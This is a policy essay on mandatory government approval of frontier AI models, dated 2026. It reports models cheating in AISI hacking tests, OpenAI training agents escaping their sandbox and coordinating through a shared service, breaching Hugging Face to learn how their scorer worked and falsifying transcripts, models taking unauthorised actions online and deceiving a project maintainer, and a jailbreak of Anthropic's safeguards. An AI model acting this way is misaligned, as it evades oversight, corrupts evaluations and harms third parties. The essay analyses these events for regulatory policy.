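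Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret, because a model that reaches its goal by cheating may lack the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI counts a model as cheating when it does something forbidden or outside the limits of the exercise to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model AISI examined cheated at least occasionally in its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. But cheating is useful evidence of whether a model obeys limits, so a regulator should read the full record of a run as well as the score.

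### When models outgrow the tests

METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives models a range of tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half.

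To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours but could only place the true figure between 5 and 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a law had set the limit at 24 hours, METR could not have said whether Opus 4.6 was over it.

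METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. But when it published the results in November, the title described abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One new task was to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may therefore not be able to write a regulator's tests soon.

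Critics of METR think that its tests make models look more capable than they are. Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic, since a computer can score all of them and mistakes rarely have consequences for the model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own use of AI. The length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete reliably grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

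These are serious objections to using the chart to predict job losses, but they matter less for hacking. An attacker can usually tell at once whether he has got in, just as an automatically scored test gives an immediate result. He may still set off an alarm, however, and the ranges AISI used in the spring did not penalize that.

American officials have made less of this evidence public. In July, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, joined AISI in a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, worked with the British to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and both reports are public. Reviews under Trump's voluntary framework can stay secret, so people outside the government have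 to rely mainly on the British for an official assessment of GPT-6 Astra. Campaigners for mandatory testing could fairly ask that the results be published too, with the dangerous details removed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 began in a company's own tests. In May, some agents that OpenAI was training were given tasks that required files they could not reach. OpenAI reports that the agents started leaving notes for one another in a shared service meant only for downloading software. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in that service to access the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed.

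OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed. A security alarm went off on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of responding to incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

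The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face a day later, when the attack was already over. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed that the company had missed many signals.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored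 them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

The agents also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. A regulator who relies on a developer's test records therefore has to know that the model could not alter them.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's earlier failures or its plans to prevent another attack, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months. This inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did in the attack, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI's models were inclined to do it.

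According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that it had failed at alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) as much as at security. Most of the activity came from a research prototype. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described it as an internal model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company never intended to release it. An approval body that reviewed models only when developers applied to release them would therefore never have reviewed this one.

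The prototype was also running without the protections that OpenAI puts on its public products. The company says those protections would have identified the attack as unsafe. If so, the model was more dangerous during testing than a version sold to the public would have been.

### When testers lose control

Anthropic's three breaches, also disclosed in July, had a simpler cause. Someone had mistakenly left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported further cases from two independent testers, one of them AISI itself.

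In late July, AISI had run 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, giving the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 19 instances, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to deceive the person in charge of an open-source project. These attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm, according to its technical report as quoted by Willison.

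The instructions were partly at fault. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, pointed out that AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But AISI treated the behaviour as more than a misunderstanding, calling it "possible, sustained, and new" (AISI).

This incident is awkward for people who want compulsory government testing, because a government tester also lost control of a model. More hacking tests will mean more chances for a model to escape. A testing law should therefore set rules for isolating models during tests, whether officials or companies run them. AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which shows that isolation need not make tests useless.

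The left-right alliance learned only part of this lesson. In their July letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". They asked for an investigation with independent auditors, followed by rules requiring companies to disclose their models' internal abilities, tests and incidents. Those rules would address what had happened. Their other requests were for checks before release, which may be good ideas but would not have protected Hugging Face.

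### Moving the checkpoint inside the company

Supporters of approval can reply that the law should act earlier. S. 2938 forbids only deployment outside the developer's custody, but Congress could require permission before a company trains a large model or lets its staff use one.

OpenAI already does something like this voluntarily. After the Hugging Face attack, it decided that Astra must pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and then restricted its use for a time before making it widely available inside the company. Automated monitors watch Astra whenever it uses tools and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI says it also paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. A checkpoint before internal use is therefore practical for at least one large developer, though OpenAI sets the pass mark and can change it.

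A legal version would be harder to design. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so permission to train would have to depend on the company's plans for security and monitoring. Officials could then examine partly trained versions at agreed points. Testing a model requires running it, so a law could not ban all internal use until the model had passed. It would have to allow the first runs in a sealed environment and require approval for wider use. Laboratories that work with dangerous viruses follow similar rules, which control the building and the staff as well as the product.

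Officials would also have to know about every large model a company trained, including prototypes it never meant to sell, which are much easier to hide than a public release. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would propose automatic monitoring of computing hardware, which might reveal a large training run. Inspectors would still need access to the company's records to see what its staff did with the model afterwards.

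The events of that summer suggest how quickly such a system would have to work. If OpenAI had told officials about the alarm of 27 June the same day, they would have had two weeks to act before agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have given OpenAI until 12 July, the second day of the break-in. Even if OpenAI had reported promptly, it might have told officials only that a test had caused some odd network traffic, because that was roughly what the staff on call believed, and an inspector would have had to ask why the agents were leaving messages for one another.

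A one-time approval, even before internal use, would probably not have been enough either, because the agents' habits developed over two months of training and testing. Continuous monitoring and quick incident reports are better suited to a danger that develops over time, and the Associated Press reports that both are now among the leading proposals in Congress. They also combine more easily with audits and emergency powers than with a single decision at release.

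### What happens after approval

A check at release also goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By 29 September, it had added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A reviewer who had approved Astra as a chatbot and coding assistant might not have tested it as an always-on agent. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took.

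Outsiders can also give a model new tools, as they did with AutoGPT in 2023, and computing may become cheap enough for an attacker to run the model for a week. An approval should therefore state which tools and how much computing the testers used, and expire when either is clearly out of date. This would mean more reviews, but otherwise officials could be vouching for a model they had tested with much weaker tools or much less computing than attackers now have.

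The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and that AISI found the safeguards on such models easy to bypass. The last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model is therefore before its release, so the argument for requiring government approval is strongest for these models.

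Officials would also need to retrain the model as an attacker might, to see whether its dangerous abilities returned. Developers sometimes try to prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this method on open-weight models that work with proteins and found that it removed the targeted abilities without doing much other damage. But it also found that further training might restore them, so a model of this kind could pass an ordinary test and become dangerous after someone retrained it.

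Blocking open-weight models hinders defenders. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, the safeguards on leading American models interfered. It used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. An official who refuses to approve a model because it is good at hacking may also deny it to people repairing the damage from attacks.

### The results that would settle the dispute

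Much of this disagreement is about facts, some of which governments could establish without an approval law. They could begin with a blind trial in which researchers train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability or habit, mix them with harmless ones and ask several teams of testers to pick them out. S. 2938 already calls for blind evaluations where feasible, and AISI has tried ten methods of detecting models that hide their abilities.

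The teams would need to be very accurate. Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and testers catch 80 per cent of these but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. They would stop four dangerous models and about ten safe ones, so roughly 70 per cent of refusals would be mistakes. If the trial showed a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, they would stop four dangerous models and only about one safe one. Requiring approval would look reasonable at the 1 per cent rate, but at 10 per cent it would be better to use the test to decide which models needed a closer look.

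Before each release, testers could also publish a forecast of the worst thing they thought the model could do. A year later, an independent group would compare the forecast with what users and attackers had managed. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was wrong within months. If government testers kept underestimating models in this way, a certificate of approval would give the public false confidence. Opponents would find it much harder to call the tests too crude if the forecasts were usually right and different teams agreed about the same model.

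Resolving the dispute over timing would require a full count of serious incidents and where each one began. Companies would have to report incidents during training and internal use as well as those involving customers. If most serious harm over the next two years starts inside the laboratories, Congress should focus on containment and inspection. If it comes mainly from customers misusing released models, or from altered copies of open-weight ones, the case for requiring testing and approval before release will be much stronger.

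## Whether officials could run the gate competently and fairly

An accurate test protects no one if the agency has too few people to run it in time. A president could also use a sound testing system to reward friendly companies and punish critics. The United States has never had an approval body for AI models, but in 2026 its officials tested models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them and shut the company out of Pentagon work.

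### What the bills would ask of the agencies

The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review each covered model. If developers kept releasing six models every three months, the agency would have about two reviews open at any time if each took 30 days, and about four if each took 60. If a careful review needs 15 specialists, the NSA would need 30 to 60, plus more to review major updates and build new tests.

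Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has the staff it would need to test frontier models, because the government classifies the agency's budget and staff numbers. The NSA employs skilled hackers with security clearances, but it might have to borrow weapons scientists from the Energy Department.

The department's national laboratories also have some of the world's fastest supercomputers. But S. 2938 would give the department only 90 days to set up a testing programme, and Britain's AISI spent five months building a single hacking range.

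Computing may be the smallest problem. At the median cost AISI reported, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra through that range cost about $2,000. The cost is low because the model runs on its developer's computers. If the Energy Department used its power under S. 2938 to demand a model's weights, it would need its own secure machines to run them, which would be a new target for foreign spies.

CAISI has tested frontier models for longer than most agencies, but on little money. For 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. By comparison, Senate appropriators recently proposed more than $60 million just to fill critical posts at the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, MeriTalk reported. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million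 to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that assessing frontier models was CAISI's job. Congress could therefore fund many more people to enforce decisions about AI and still leave the government with too few who can judge whether those decisions are right.

### Government testers or licensed private ones

Gottheimer's argument that outside testers cannot replace government reviewers is stronger on capacity than on security clearances. The government already clears contractors' employees, and contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The government could clear a private evaluator's biologists in the same way.

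The case for private evaluators is that they could grow faster than an agency. They can pay closer to what AI companies pay, and developers would cover the cost, so the evaluators wouldn't have to wait for Congress to fund them. With several evaluators, a president would also find it harder to pressure them all, and developers could hire another if one lost its licence for poor work.

But the Commerce Department would still need experts of its own, because officials who did not understand the evaluators' methods could not tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. CNA reported that Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with Commerce, which may involve less scrutiny than a licence. Private firms could probably do much of the routine testing, while government scientists handled tests that depend on secret weapons data. The government would then need fewer officials, but they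 would need the same expertise.

### Why Anthropic switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked suspicious requests. Anthropic had spent weeks testing these safeguards with the US government, AISI and private firms.

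Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly then told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

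Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

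The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. It had led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to gain most from this evidence, but the government published none of its own when it acted. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the danger grave. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only after it refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

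### An export rule used as a recall

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Commerce had used such letters before, for example to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Lutnick relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

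The export rules were a poor fit for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order. Most customers use the model over the internet and never receive a copy. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security had published three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the regulation covers military intelligence in a set group of countries, but the order also applied to customers such as a Canadian lawyer. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

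Few officials had to agree to the order. Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. When asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler would not confirm the call but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

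On 18 June, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, what would persuade them to lift the order and who would decide. A company dealing with an ordinary regulator could look up most of those answers in a rulebook.

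### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff began negotiating at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The company trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with an order to withdraw the model.

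On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's customers regained access the next day, 19 days after losing it. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

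*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2026) quoted Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that his voluntary system did not authorise licensing.

The episode shows that officials can work quickly, since they and Anthropic dealt with one narrow flaw in under three weeks. But a company that has tested its safeguards with officials would reasonably expect one part of the government to know what another was about to do. It also needs to know how strong its safeguards must be. No developer can yet block every jailbreak, so if one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, hardly any model could stay on sale.

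### The Pentagon ban

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

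Officials went well beyond cancelling a contract. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin described the government's record justifying these measures as "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled on 27 August that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*.

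A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld part of the ban by two votes to one. The Pentagon had used two laws, and the outcome depended on their wording. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explained that the law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The other law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

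The two disputes make it reasonable to suspect that the June order was further punishment of Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved he was right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein also cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

There is also evidence that security concerns motivated the order against Anthropic. The warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Commerce lifted the order once the company had changed its safeguards. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though this was a request rather than an order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some critics thought Anthropic had invited the restrictions by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Because Lutnick applied no published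 standard, outsiders can't compare his decision with the rules to check whether he was punishing Anthropic or acting on a real fear about security.

### Review rules that outsiders cannot read

The White House has not published the rules for its voluntary reviews, so companies outside its circle face a similar problem. In their September protest to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers from the left and right said that priority access to models carried a power "to deny or restrict access for the general public". The non-profit Protect Democracy sued the administration that month for the framework and an explanation of its legal authority, Semafor's Ashley Gold reported.

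The hacking tests need to stay secret, but that does not justify withholding what counts as a fail, the deadlines, the names of the officials who decide, or how a company can object.

The secrecy also hides favouritism among customers. When Commerce eased its order in June, it listed in an annex to its letter the organisations that could use Mythos 5. A bank on the list could use the model to look for flaws in its systems while a rival waited. Sam Altman, whose company had been asked to restrict its own model, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

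### Two lessons from the same events

Opponents of approval can point out that Trump's administration did all this without an approval law. With one, officials would not need to stretch an export rule or explain why a popular product had vanished, because they could leave a company's application unanswered. Fable's customers noticed at once when they lost it, but the public would not miss a model it had never used. A company waiting for permission might also stop publicly criticizing the president to avoid a longer wait.

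Supporters reply that the government already has this power, but without standards, deadlines or a proper appeal. Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the voluntary path. A law could require officials to test comparable models in the same way, share their evidence with the developer and decide by a fixed date. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under such a law. So does Rozenshtein, at least if Washington intends to keep switching models on and off. A similar complaint published by the Cato Institute in June argued that Congress should write the rules and that companies must be able to know them in advance.

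The supporters are right that defeating an approval bill would leave officials' existing powers in place, but so would passing one that didn't limit those powers. If Congress created an approval body and left export controls unchanged, a company could get approval and still receive an "is informed" letter days later. Anthropic's draft bill would deal with this by barring every other agency from suspending models. That might go too far, since export officials may have good reason to stop a company from sending its weights to a hostile army. Congress could instead keep export controls on the weights but require any order against ordinary customer access to meet the new law's standards.

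The Pentagon cases are a reason not to rely too heavily on a statute. Anthropic won under the law that required an adversary but lost under the one that referred to manipulation. A bill that let officials refuse any "unsafe" model would give a hostile administration grounds to refuse almost any capable model, because nearly all of them are unsafe in some respect.

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

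The Humans First letter cited aviation as a model of strict certification. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows that even a regulator with decades of experience can come to depend on the company it regulates.

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator while staying on the company's payroll. This helps because the engineers who design an aircraft know it best, and the FAA could not afford to hire enough people to repeat their work. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

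The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser at each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Important FAA officials did not understand how much the system had changed. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its report.

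The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, two days before the FAA did.

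In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of the employees delegated to act for the FAA who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say over who may act for it and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

AI regulators could become dependent in much the same way. As part of the settlement in June, Anthropic offered government evaluators staff to work beside them and a large amount of computing power for their tests. If an agency is short of both, refusing the offer might mean worse testing. But if the developer owns most of the computers and employs most of the people who understand the model, officials may struggle to ask questions that the developer would rather avoid.

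Updates would be a particular danger. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, after regulators had formed their understanding of it. An AI company can change its model far more easily. If the company alone decides which changes are large enough for a new review, officials may vouch for a model they have never tested.

Some delegation may still be reasonable, since airlines fly millions of people safely in aircraft certified partly by the manufacturers. But the comparison suggests that the regulator should choose the company's delegates, let them report problems to it directly, and repeat some of the most important tests with its own staff.

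### Matching safeguards to failures

Published criteria would be the best protection against unequal treatment. If a law had specified the dangerous ability, the kind of evidence required and how to compare a model with those already on sale, Anthropic could have shown in June that its rivals' models did the same thing. Lutnick would then have had to restrict them too or withdraw his order. The criteria would help less if the agency lacked the skill to apply them.

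The president can fire a commerce secretary at will and, in practice, can also fire the head of the NSA, as Trump did in April 2025. An official with a fixed six-year term could refuse the White House more safely, provided the law allowed dismissal only for good cause. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to impose that condition. A fixed term would also protect an incompetent official, or one too close to the companies.

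Courts can correct an unlawful decision, but they have to act quickly to be useful. Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon ban came six months after Trump announced the ban. The suspension of Fable lasted only 19 days and ended a week after Legion LegalTech sued. A law could require a hearing within days, but judges often defer to the government on security. When the appeals court refused in April to pause the Pentagon's designation, it weighed the military's needs during a conflict against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported.

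Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, are better at finding out what happened. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read the messages that passed between Amazon, the White House and Lutnick's office before 12 June, including classified ones, and establish whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw first. Inspectors general can also show when an agency relies on the companies it regulates, as the Transportation Department's did when he traced how the FAA had delegated certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing. But they usually investigate after the damage is done, and they can't overturn a decision. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. Trump fired about 17 of them in his first week back in office, and although a federal judge later found that he had broken the law, she did not reinstate them.

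## What approval would cost in delay, competition and the race with China

Even a competent and fair agency takes time to decide, and frontier models go out of date quickly. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would give the NSA up to 60 days to finish a review, so 60 days is a fair figure for testing the complaint that the delay would do too much harm.

### Sixty days against the pace of the field

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines results from more than 50 standard tests into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, and they held it for a median of 49 days. Only four led for more than 60 days, though the newest was still ahead when Epoch counted.

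If one company had to wait 60 days and its competitors did not, a competitor would usually release a better model before the company's own went on sale.

But an approval law would make the competitors wait too. Say one laboratory finishes a model on 1 March and a rival finishes a better one on 20 April. If both wait 60 days, the models come out on 30 April and 19 June, and the first laboratory still leads for 50 days. Each company would also lose less than it might fear, because the model that replaces its own would arrive 60 days later. Its main extra expense would be having money tied up for longer. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, a 60-day delay would cost about $16 million.

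Reviews of different lengths could change the order in which companies release their models. If the rival's better model was ready on 21 March and needed only a 30-day review, it would come out on 20 April, ten days before the model finished three weeks earlier. The NSA could extend one review and not another, so a temporary shortage of reviewers might determine which company led.

Users would bear a more lasting cost. The index's top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Over 60 days, that comes to:

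14 × 60/365 ≈ 2.3 points

The public would always be using models about 2.3 points behind the ones it would otherwise have. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. A translator might never notice the difference, but it could matter a lot to a security team trying to find a flaw before an attacker does.

This estimate assumes that the hold postpones releases without slowing development, which is plausible if companies can keep working on a model during its review. The delay would be shorter than 60 days if officials tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests, and longer if the NSA demanded changes. Epoch's figures also exaggerate how often the lead changes, because they count any rise in the score, however small. If Epoch counted only statistically clear gains, several of the leads would last somewhat longer.

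### What drug approval cost

The best evidence on the drawbacks of approval comes from medicine. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a study of the 1962 law that made companies prove a drug was effective before selling it. The number of drugs with new active ingredients introduced in the United States fell from roughly 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

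Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and he blamed the law for the shortfall. He inferred the value of the missing drugs from the quantities and prices at which new drugs sold. He concluded that patients lost far more by going without useful drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He estimated the net loss as equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

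Critics found several problems with Peltzman's analysis. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that evidence, American regulation did real damage, but less than Peltzman claimed. Counting drugs also gives a slight variation on an existing pill the same weight as a cure. And when expert panels reviewed some 3,400 older products under the 1962 law, regulators eventually judged about three in ten ineffective, which suggests that patients had been wasting more money than Peltzman thought.

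Congress later shortened the wait while still requiring approval. In 1992 it let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted targets for how fast it would decide. By the end of the decade, the typical approval time for an ordinary new drug had fallen from about two years to just over one. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

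The targets may have made drug approvals less safe. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and two colleagues reported in the same year that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but kept their main conclusion. An FDA reviewer who misses a target can still refuse the drug. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the NSA would lose the power to refuse a model once it missed its deadline, so its reviewers would have a stronger reason to hurry. It would be safer to copy the drug law's fees, which pay for more reviewers, than to set a tight deadline.

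Both sides of the drug calculation depend on things that never happened. No record identifies the patients who died because nobody developed a medicine they needed, or the children whom a refused drug would have harmed. Researchers can at least estimate how many lives are lost when a drug is delayed, by multiplying the lives it saves each month, based on trial results, by the months of delay.

No trial gives a comparable figure for an AI model. Programmers, doctors and students use it for different things, and during a delay they still have the previous version. There is also no past rate for the disasters that officials hope to prevent. But researchers could already learn something, without an approval law, by studying the first 60 days after each release, including how many software flaws defenders repaired with the new model and how many attackers used it.

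### Moats, cartels and exemptions

Bannon wants frontier AI models to require government approval, but he also thinks AI companies are exploiting the public's alarm. Scripps News reported that at the September assembly in Washington, he accused them of using a crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". If the government's demands are expensive to meet, they protect rich companies from new competitors that can't afford to comply.

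The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described this kind of alliance in a 1983 article. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers made money from it. Even if the Baptists were sincere, Yandle's account is a reason to check which business would profit from the details of a rule.

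AI companies don't fit the role of bootleggers very well. Altman proposed licences in 2023, and the Institute for Security and Technology noted that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. But the industry's fears helped to stop the first version of Trump's voluntary order, and Anthropic's October draft would have made it harder for officials to halt a model. The Institute also noted that OpenAI's proposed framework covers preemption of state laws in much more detail than test methods or thresholds. A company that mainly wanted to shut out start-ups would care a great deal about where the threshold fell, so OpenAI seems more interested in escaping state laws.

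The thresholds in the bills would exempt most small developers. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 Pro model with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The model scored about as well on the index as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. A start-up that matched DeepSeek's efficiency could build a model close to the previous year's best without entering the testing programme. The House draft of June would also exempt smaller developers from its heaviest duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

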